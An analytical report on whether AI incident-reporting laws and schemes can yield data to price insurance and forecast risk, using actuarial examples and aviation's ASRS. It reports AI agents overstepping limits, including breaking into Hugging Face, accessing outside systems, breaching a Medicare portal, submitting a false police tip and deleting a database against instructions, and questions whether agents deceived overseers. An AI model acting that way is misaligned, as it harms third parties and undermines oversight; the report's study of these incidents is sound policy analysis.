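# Whether AI incident reporting will yield data good enough to price and forecast risk

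## What prices and forecasts need from incident records

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system contributed to harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, gives two examples. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after its user told it to freeze all changes. Until recently, the public record of such events was mostly press reports that volunteers and researchers had collected. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require, or will soon require, some developers to report serious incidents to a public authority.

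Regulators and engineers can learn from a single incident report, but insurers and forecasters need numbers drawn from many. A forecaster has to estimate how much harm to expect from systems that are still spreading, and an insurer has to price a year of cover before it knows what that year will cost. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports demand for AI cover among 600 corporate insurance decision-makers surveyed in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more to get it. It is still unclear whether incident records can supply the numbers, and much of the evidence comes from older reporting schemes.

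The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents to public authorities. Its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential accounts of hazards and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) from people who work in US aviation. MAUDE is the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse event reports on medical devices. Breach notification laws, which began in the US with a California statute, require organisations that lose control of personal data to tell the people affected.

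### Exposure, frequency and severity

Unlike most sellers, an insurer must set a price before it knows what its product will cost, because it is promising to pay for events that have not happened yet. Actuaries estimate those costs from a small set of quantities. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) gives the standard definitions.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity that could produce a loss. The unit is one house for one year in home insurance, and typically a hundred dollars of annual payroll in US workers' compensation. For AI, the unit might be a conversation or a deployment-year, meaning one AI system running at one customer for one year. *Frequency* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and *severity* is the size of the loss from one incident, usually in money. Frequency times average severity gives the *pure premium*, the expected loss per unit of exposure.

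In Werner and Modlin's illustration, an insurer covers 2 million exposures and receives 100,000 claims (demands for payment under a policy), which cost it $300 million. The frequency is therefore 5%, the average severity is $3,000 per claim and the pure premium is $150 per exposure. Customers pay more than the pure premium because the insurer must also cover claims handling, commissions, overheads and a profit. If the average premium is $200, 75% of premium income goes to losses.

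Turning incident counts into rates requires a measure of exposure as the denominator, and the best measure may be impossible to obtain. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) gives the example of product liability, where the number of products currently in use might be the ideal measure but an insurer would generally have no way to find it out. Exposure should be easier to measure for AI, at least in principle, because companies that serve models over the internet can meter every request. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price on such usage data. They call company size a crude substitute, since a firm that occasionally summarises internal documents runs much less risk than one with fleets of customer-service agents. However, the usage data is held by private companies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends going to deployers for their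 own audit data instead of relying only on public incident databases.

### Why a count of reports is not a frequency

An insurer can have a good measure of exposure and still get the price badly wrong, because the record holds reports and the insurer pays for incidents. The *reporting probability* is the share of incidents that reach the record. On average, then:

reports = exposure × frequency × reporting probability

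The incident rate cannot be worked out from the number of reports and the exposure alone, because a low count may mean that few incidents happened or that few people reported them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove a version of this for residents' reports of fallen trees and similar problems to city governments. They show that if an analyst discards duplicate reports of the same incident, the remaining data cannot separate how often incidents occur from how readily people report them.

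In an invented example, an insurer has 40 incident reports from 2,000 deployment-years of an AI system, with an average loss of $250,000. If every incident was reported, the pure premium is $5,000 per deployment-year. If only one in five was reported, there were 200 incidents, and the price also depends on losses from the 160 unreported ones.

| What the insurer assumes | Incidents | Total loss | Pure premium |
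|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident reached the record | 40 | $10 million | $5,000 |
| 160 more, averaging $250,000 | 200 | $50 million | $25,000 |
| 160 more, averaging $20,000 | 200 | $13.2 million | $6,600 |

Both lower rows have a frequency of 10%, five times what the record suggests, but one price is nearly four times the other. So the insurer needs to know which incidents are missing as well as how many. If it trusted the record and aimed to spend 75 cents of each premium dollar on losses, it would charge about $6,670. If the missing losses are small, claims would use up nearly all of that premium, leaving almost nothing for expenses. If they are large, the insurer would pay out $3.75 in claims for every dollar it takes in.

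An insurer that knew the exact reporting probability could calculate how often incidents happen, but could still only place the price within a wide range. *Quantifying Automation Risk* borrows a method from the economist Charles Manski that puts bounds around an estimate instead of correcting it. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. In the invented example, the pure premium would stay at $5,000 if the unreported incidents cost nothing, and rise to $85,000 if each cost $1 million, which might be the most a policy pays.

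There is a decent case that the missing incidents are mostly small. Liu and colleagues find that residents report more hazardous problems at substantially higher rates, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* similarly notes that AI incident databases favour highly visible events. The case is weaker for losses that end in a legal dispute, because companies have the most reason to hide their worst incidents. Trout and colleagues point out that many such disputes settle out of court and that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. Press collections and schemes that depend on companies' own reports therefore probably miss different kinds of incidents, and neither can show from its own records whether the missing ones are mostly small.

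Incident records often contain no loss figures to average. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to US investors, has no data on what the incidents cost. Trout and colleagues know of hardly any public incident database with exact dollar figures.

Liu and colleagues use repeat reports to estimate how quickly people report incidents such as fallen trees. The first report establishes that an incident exists. The analyst then counts later reports of each incident up to the time when the city inspects it, adds them up across all incidents, and divides by the total time over which they could have arrived. In data from New York and Chicago, some neighbourhoods report three times as quickly as others, even after allowing for the kind of incident. In the basic model, reports arrive at an average rate λ for as long as the incident lasts, a time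 T, so the probability that an incident is reported at all is 1 − e^(−λT). If neighbours send a report every ten days on average, and each tree is gone after five days, about 39% of trees reach the record. But the method needs incidents that stay visible to many independent witnesses, which might include a chatbot failure that thousands of users run into, but not a wrong answer to one customer.

The reporting probability also depends on when someone checks the record. *Reporting delay* is the time between an incident and its appearance in the record. Insurers track the accident date and the report date separately. They set money aside for claims that have arisen but that nobody has reported yet, and for known claims that turn out to cost more than first estimated. A forecaster who doesn't adjust for reporting delay will tend to see an apparent fall in frequency in the latest year, because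 some of that year's incidents haven't been reported yet.

### How many claims are enough

Perfect reporting would still leave the problem of chance. Forty incidents in a year could easily have been 30 or 50. Actuaries deal with this through *credibility*, the weight that they give to a body of loss data. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, write it as:

estimate = Z × observation + (1 − Z) × other information

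Z lies between 0 and 1, and the classical method first calculates how many claims are needed for a Z of 1. That number depends on the accuracy required, which is commonly that the estimate falls within 5% of the true value with 90% probability. If claims follow a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a steady average rate, a count with an expected value of n has a standard deviation of √n. A normal distribution has 90% of its mass within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. So 5% of n has to equal 1.645√n, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

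With fewer claims than that, Z is the square root of the ratio of observed claims to the standard. Forty claims give a Z of √(40 / 1,082), or about 0.19. With that Z, an insurer that expected one incident per 100 deployment-years and observed two would revise its estimate to about 1.2.

At two incidents per 100 deployment-years, it takes about 54,000 deployment-years to accumulate 1,082 claims. An insurer with 2,000 deployments would need 27 years to collect that many, while a pool of insurers with 54,000 deployments would need one year. This difference matters a great deal for AI because old data goes out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect loss data to lose its value within months too. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem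 in cyber insurance, where exposure keeps changing even for insurers with years of experience.

The figure of 1,082 claims is also optimistic. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts it only for frequency, and only where the risks are alike and independent of one another. Deployments that share an underlying model may not be independent, since one faulty update can affect many customers at once. In Mahler and Dean's more general formula, the number of claims required grows in proportion to the ratio of the claim count's variance to its mean. If the variance were three times the mean, the insurer would need about 3,250 claims.

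Estimating a pure premium takes even more data, because loss sizes vary as well as claim counts. The number of claims needed for full credibility is multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of loss sizes divided by their mean. In one of Mahler and Dean's examples, the mean loss is $2,000 and the standard deviation is $4,000, so the number needed rises from 1,082 claims to 5,410. Forty claims would then get a weight of less than 0.09.

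AI losses could easily be more uneven than that. In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, a few very large events make up much of the total. Suppose that one of the 40 invented incidents cost $8 million and the other 39 cost about $51,000 each. The average is still $250,000 and the pure premium is still $5,000, but the pure premium would have been $1,000 without the large loss and $9,000 with a second one. If all future losses followed this pattern, full credibility would require nearly 28,000 claims, and 40 claims would get a weight of about 0.04. Actuaries commonly cap individual losses before averaging them, which makes the remaining data more credible, but they still have to price the amounts above the cap.

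Credibility accounts for random variation but not for under-reporting. If each incident has a one-in-five chance of being reported, 1,082 reports yield a stable estimate that is only one-fifth of the true frequency.

An estimate with a low Z can still be useful if the other information is good. Early nuclear insurers had almost no accident data and estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this was of the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was not. The other information for AI agents is still limited. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring them, finds no systematic claim histories. It uses outside loss records, such as cyber claims, to check whether its assumed severities are on a sensible scale, but does not estimate frequencies from them.

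### Four uses of the same records

People want incident data to spot new hazards, compare products, set premiums and forecast totals. Records good enough for spotting hazards can be inadequate for the other three uses, which is one reason people can disagree sharply about how good a database is.

An analyst can identify a hazard from one detailed, credible report, preferably one filed soon after the incident. An engineer at another company who reads that Replit's agent deleted live data can revoke a coding agent's permission to do the same, without knowing how often agents delete live data. Identifying a hazard requires no estimate of exposure or of the probability that an incident is reported.

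Comparing products requires exposure for each product and a common definition of an incident. It doesn't require the true frequency if both products have the same reporting probability, because that probability cancels out of the ratio. Different reporting probabilities distort the comparison. Suppose product A has 30 reports from 1,000 deployment-years and product B has 10 from the same exposure. A looks three times as dangerous, but if A's customers report 60% of incidents and B's report 20%, both products have the same frequency of 5 incidents per 100 deployment-years. Differences in definition also distort comparisons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from contributors, and 9,218 in a monitor that the OECD builds from news articles. The two define an incident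 slightly differently and probably draw on many of the same sources.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate the level of risk in money, for the deployments it will cover next year and the losses its policy will pay for. Many entries in public collections fall outside that scope. Trout and colleagues mention diffuse harms to society, which no insurer covers because nobody can sue over them. But an insurer can tolerate a good deal of error because it chooses the terms. The American Academy of Actuaries describes how insurers in a new market protect themselves by setting low limits on what they pay and leaving a large share of each loss to the customer. They can therefore quote a price even with poor data, but the cover they offer is narrow.

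Someone who forecasts total harm has no such protection, because the total includes uninsured losses and the part of each loss above any policy limit. The forecaster also needs to know how exposure will grow, and whether incident frequency and reporting habits will change. Suppose the invented system spreads from 2,000 deployments to 4,000 in the year a reporting law takes effect, and the law raises the probability that an incident is reported from one in five to two in five. Reports rise from 40 to 160, although the number of incidents has only doubled and the frequency per deployment is unchanged.

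## What AI incident laws put on record, and who can see it

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. But the EU and US laws exclude many events that an AI insurer would pay for, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the best-known incident of 2026.

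### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one definition of a serious incident and two duties that rely on it. The definition is in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
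- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, and its list of harms omits purely financial loss. A hiring tool that discriminates could cause a serious incident whose cost no one can estimate. A count of serious incidents would therefore mix deaths with events that may produce no insured loss.

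Article 73 applies the definition to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk. AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk too. Air Canada's refund chatbot and Replit's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, although each caused the kind of loss a business might insure against.

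The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. This authority is the national regulator for products already on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no more than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

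These time limits start when the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The law doesn't limit how long it can take to discover an incident. If a recruitment system rejects qualified applicants for a year before anyone notices, the provider can report it a year after the first rejection and still be on time.

Article 73 also requires less reporting where other EU law already requires reports. Some providers of stand-alone systems have equivalent duties under other laws, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI in medical devices. If a diagnostic device that uses AI contributes to a patient's death, the death is reported under medical device law and may never appear in the AI Act's records. This spares companies from filing twice, but anyone who wants to count all incidents has to combine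 records from several regimes.

The second duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, sets deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, according to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026).

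### What a report contains

The Code of Practice also lists what a developer's report should contain: the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and its role, and the developer's response. The developer should also analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

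That is a good list for an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident. An actuary would find three things missing:

- **The loss in money.** A developer might mention a sum when it describes the harm, but the Code doesn't require one.
- **Exposure.** A developer needn't say how many conversations or deployments the model handled in the period.
- **Nil returns.** A nil return is a statement that a company had no incidents to report.

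Without nil returns, readers of the record cannot tell whether a developer that filed nothing had no incidents or failed to report them. Suppose that ten developers must report incidents and that two of them file one report each. The rate is 0.2 incidents per developer if the other eight had none, but 1 if they each had one and did not report it.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of incident reporting for high-risk AI systems is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns, and the second is to hold providers accountable. Neither aim requires an accurate incident rate, and the Commission did not design the system for pricing or forecasting risk.

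The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a high-risk reporting template on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. It does not seem to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Until it does, two providers with the same kind of incident could reasonably disagree about whether to report it.

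### When high-risk reporting starts

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Omnibus's effect on Article 73 is less clear. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms that the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading, the duty to report has applied since August 2026. The law firm White & Case also notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the deferral leaves other obligations for high-risk systems in place, though it is referring mainly to transparency rules.

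However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. Until they apply, it is unclear who counts as a provider of a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably binds nobody. Two other parts of the Omnibus fit this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, which providers are supposed to use to find out about incidents. And when the Omnibus moves machinery into a separate regime, it treats Article 73 as one of the high-risk rules that should apply from August 2028. Probably no Article 73 reports are due before December 2027, though a court could decide otherwise.

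Even then, the record will miss many of the systems in use. A stand-alone system that is on the market before December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so do new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Early reports will therefore come from new and redesigned systems, while nobody has to report incidents caused by older ones. An insurer whose customers use both couldn't safely apply the incident rate for the new and redesigned systems to the older ones.

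The Omnibus also changed who receives the reports. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Reports on the high-risk systems in this group will go to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident reported to them. The Commission should therefore learn of nearly every incident that providers report, and could publish an EU total.

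### A much higher threshold in the US

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
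2. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
3. A catastrophic risk comes about. The threshold here is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

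An AI error that cost a company $900 million and injured nobody would not qualify under any of the three harm categories. The laws apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, so a hospital or bank that deploys a model does not have to file reports.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's reporting limit is 72 hours. A California report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't include a loss figure or a measure of exposure. Arnold and Llerena say the reports contain too little information even for regulators.

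There is still no federal equivalent. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors may well find incidents, but an agreement to hire them doesn't create a record that outsiders can use to count those incidents.

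### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test of hacking ability.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report this. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Public accounts didn't settle whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. They may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to complete the task. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and that condition is arguably met because this test was designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think materially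 increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

Any claim that the break-in demonstrated no increase in risk is open to challenge, because OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so it may not settle whether the break-in was reportable.

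In the EU, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. The Code of Practice supports the first claim by setting a reporting deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the breach must still fall under one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and the only plausible one for a break-in with limited financial damage is serious harm to property.

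Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers contest its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. One could see the breach as a laboratory test that went wrong, or as one that stopped being a laboratory test when it reached another company's servers. The second view seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since the breach harmed an outside company, but the first has some support in the wording, because the Act treats real-world testing as a planned trial.

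The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent information requests about the breach and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office sent them because it found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

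The breach would be hard to price even with a perfect report. The agents were working inside OpenAI, so the number of customer conversations or deployments would not be the right measure of exposure. The loss also fell on a company that was not using the agents. An insurer that covers Hugging Face against cyberattacks would want to know how much hacking OpenAI's models do in testing, but it has no obvious way to find out.

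### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two other OpenAI incidents give better evidence of how likely companies are to report. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegations. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026), a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

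Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the website incident. Hennis writes that it did, and that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this while warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Euractiv, which covered the same warning, says that it did not. Euractiv is probably right, because its article is later and the outlet was in direct contact with the Commission. Hennis's argument that OpenAI had no duty to report doesn't depend on whether it did. The argument is that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant site fall far short of serious harm to property.

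If Euractiv is right, the AI Office received a formal report on one of these three incidents. The reporting probability was therefore one in three if all three were serious incidents, or 100% if only the Hugging Face breach was. Which figure is right depends on the definition of a serious incident, which the Commission has yet to clarify. The three are also a poor sample, since they are the ones that journalists and researchers found out about.

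Developers have incentives to report both too little and too much. Filing a report invites scrutiny, but a developer that doesn't file risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover. The Next Web reported, however, that the AI Office's enforcement unit had only 36 people when it gained its powers in August 2026. To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis suggests that a company under public pressure might even report events below the threshold. That would help regulators, but reports could then rise after a scandal without any change in the number of serious incidents.

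### Months between incident and disclosure

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the harm categories in the US state laws would not have covered the breach.

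Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

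| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Three weeks at most |
| False tip to police | July | About two months later | About two months |
| Medicare portal breach | June | September | About three months |
| RubyGems | May | September | About four months |
| Most of OpenAI's 19 cases | May or June | By 16 October | Up to five and a half months |

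Except for the Hugging Face breach, all of these delays are far longer than the 15 days that the EU and California allow. That doesn't show that anyone missed a legal deadline, since most of the events may not have been reportable and the 15 days start only at discovery. Each delay includes the time the company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. To separate the two, an analyst would need the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident. For the German-language website, Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything in public.

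A forecaster who counted OpenAI's incidents in early August would probably have seen one large event in July and little before it. By mid-October, most of the known cases dated from May and June.

### Who can see the reports

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they collect. Arnold and Llerena note that the article lets them share this information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Insurers and researchers have no comparable right of access. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems but no public database of incidents.

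Outsiders have so far learned about EU filings mainly from spokespeople's answers to journalists, which can lack detail. Hennis complains that the Commission wouldn't give the date of the filing he describes or the article of the Act it was made under. The AI Office also gets much of its information in other ways. Its main tool since 2025 has been informal dialogue with companies about compliance, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and the Commission promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) to keep submissions confidential.

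California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one on the Hugging Face breach. The state must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year from January 2027. With a threshold this high and only a handful of developers, the summary may contain too few incidents to analyse, and readers may easily guess which developer each one involved. Some of the state laws also restrict what agencies can share with other parts of government. Arnold and Llerena worry that useful findings will stay inside a state agency in Illinois.

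The confidentiality rules bind the authorities, so an insurer can still ask an applicant, as a condition of cover, for copies of everything it has filed. This would help the insurer judge that applicant, but it wouldn't reveal the incident rate across the market, which an insurer needs most when a customer has had no incidents yet.

### How many reports to expect

Neither the Commission nor California appears to have published a count. More than a year after the reporting duty for general-purpose models began, the only formal EU report on these events that both Euractiv and Bastians and Herbosch confirm is the one on Hugging Face. There may be others that nobody has made public.

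The number of reports on those models can still be roughly estimated. If five developers are in scope and each has one incident a year as serious as the Hugging Face breach, there would be five reports a year. If the threshold caught all 19 of OpenAI's published cases, those cases represent half a year, and each of the other four developers has just as many, there would be 190 reports a year, which is a generous upper figure. The simplest standard for full credibility, 1,082 claims, would take about 216 years to reach at the low rate and nearly six at the high one. Even six years is far too long for data that goes out of date so quickly. The state laws would yield even fewer reports, quite possibly none in most years.

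These figures also assume everyone agrees on what counts as one incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the attack as one incident, which makes sense for an insurer that would pay one claim. A forecaster estimating how often agents join an attack might prefer to count all 700.

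High-risk systems could produce far more reports, because they have many more providers and make decisions about large numbers of people. But nobody can estimate the total with much confidence before the rules apply. If providers filed one report a year for every 100 systems, the law would have to cover about 108,000 systems to produce 1,082 reports a year. Those reports would cover uses ranging from exam grading to border control, and an insurer pricing recruitment software could use only a fraction of them.

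## Voluntary confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

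ASRS, which NASA has run since April 1976, passes on warnings like that one and seems to do it well. But its reports can't show how often anything happens, and a separate NASA project to measure that ended in a congressional hearing.

### How ASRS handles a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 of them. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53%, other civilian pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 3% each.

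The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the scheme and gives people a reason to use it. Someone who has broken a rule and reports it to NASA can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes the conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
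- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA ran the first version of the scheme itself in 1975 and offered a similar waiver, but this immunity was not enough to win people's trust. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes misgivings in the industry about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to take over.

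Two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports that describe the same event. They choose some for full analysis, and an analyst codes these using a standard taxonomy, sometimes after phoning the reporter for more detail. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and sends back a date-stamped strip from the top of the form, which serves as proof of filing if the FAA opens a case. It then destroys the original report and adds the anonymous record to a public database.

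If a report describes a fixable hazard, ASRS alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, but it cannot order them to act. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to find a discrepancy between two navigation charts. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

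The scheme is cheap for its size. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected to process up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year for about $3 million, or about $24 a report. Airlines forward 85% of the reports from their own internal schemes, so most reporters no longer deal with NASA directly.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

The FAA advises that ASRS data should generally not be used to work out distributions or trends. Aviation has good measures of exposure, so the difficulty is the unknown probability that an event is reported. That probability varies between groups of people and kinds of event, and it can change quickly.

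Between 2001 and 2011, the number of reports that air traffic controllers sent directly to ASRS peaked at 1,689, in 2006. The FAA then introduced a new reporting programme for controllers, which passed copies to ASRS. In 2010, ASRS received 8,474 reports through that programme alone, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). The increase presumably came from the new programme rather than from a fivefold rise in controllers' mistakes.

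News can have a similar effect. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a spike in reports of wrong runway use in 2006, after a fatal accident in Kentucky in which pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway. An analyst who knew only the ASRS counts might have concluded that pilots were making this mistake more often.

Immunity also affects which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may report it to avoid a penalty, an incentive that a pilot who hits a bird doesn't have. The FAA says reporting for self-protection is becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the scheme. Even so, the record probably overrepresents inadvertent rule violations relative to other hazards and underrepresents deliberate ones, which get no immunity.

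Any change in the total is therefore easy to interpret favourably. ASRS reports rose 11% in 2023, to 106,087, and NASA called this a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In a separate voluntary scheme, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that better safety and seasonal effects may explain the fall, but that lower participation may also have contributed. Both favourable readings could be right, but the counts can't confirm either.

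The public database is a further selection from the reports submitted. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share that enter it at less than 20%, and Rosenkrans estimates 13% for 2008–2011. Analysts include every report that they code as one of a few serious types, such as a near midair collision, and choose the rest by judgement. Near midair collisions will therefore make up a larger share of the database than of submitted reports. ASRS's director told Rosenkrans that flat funding limited how many reports ASRS could select. So the number of records in a given year partly reflects the budget.

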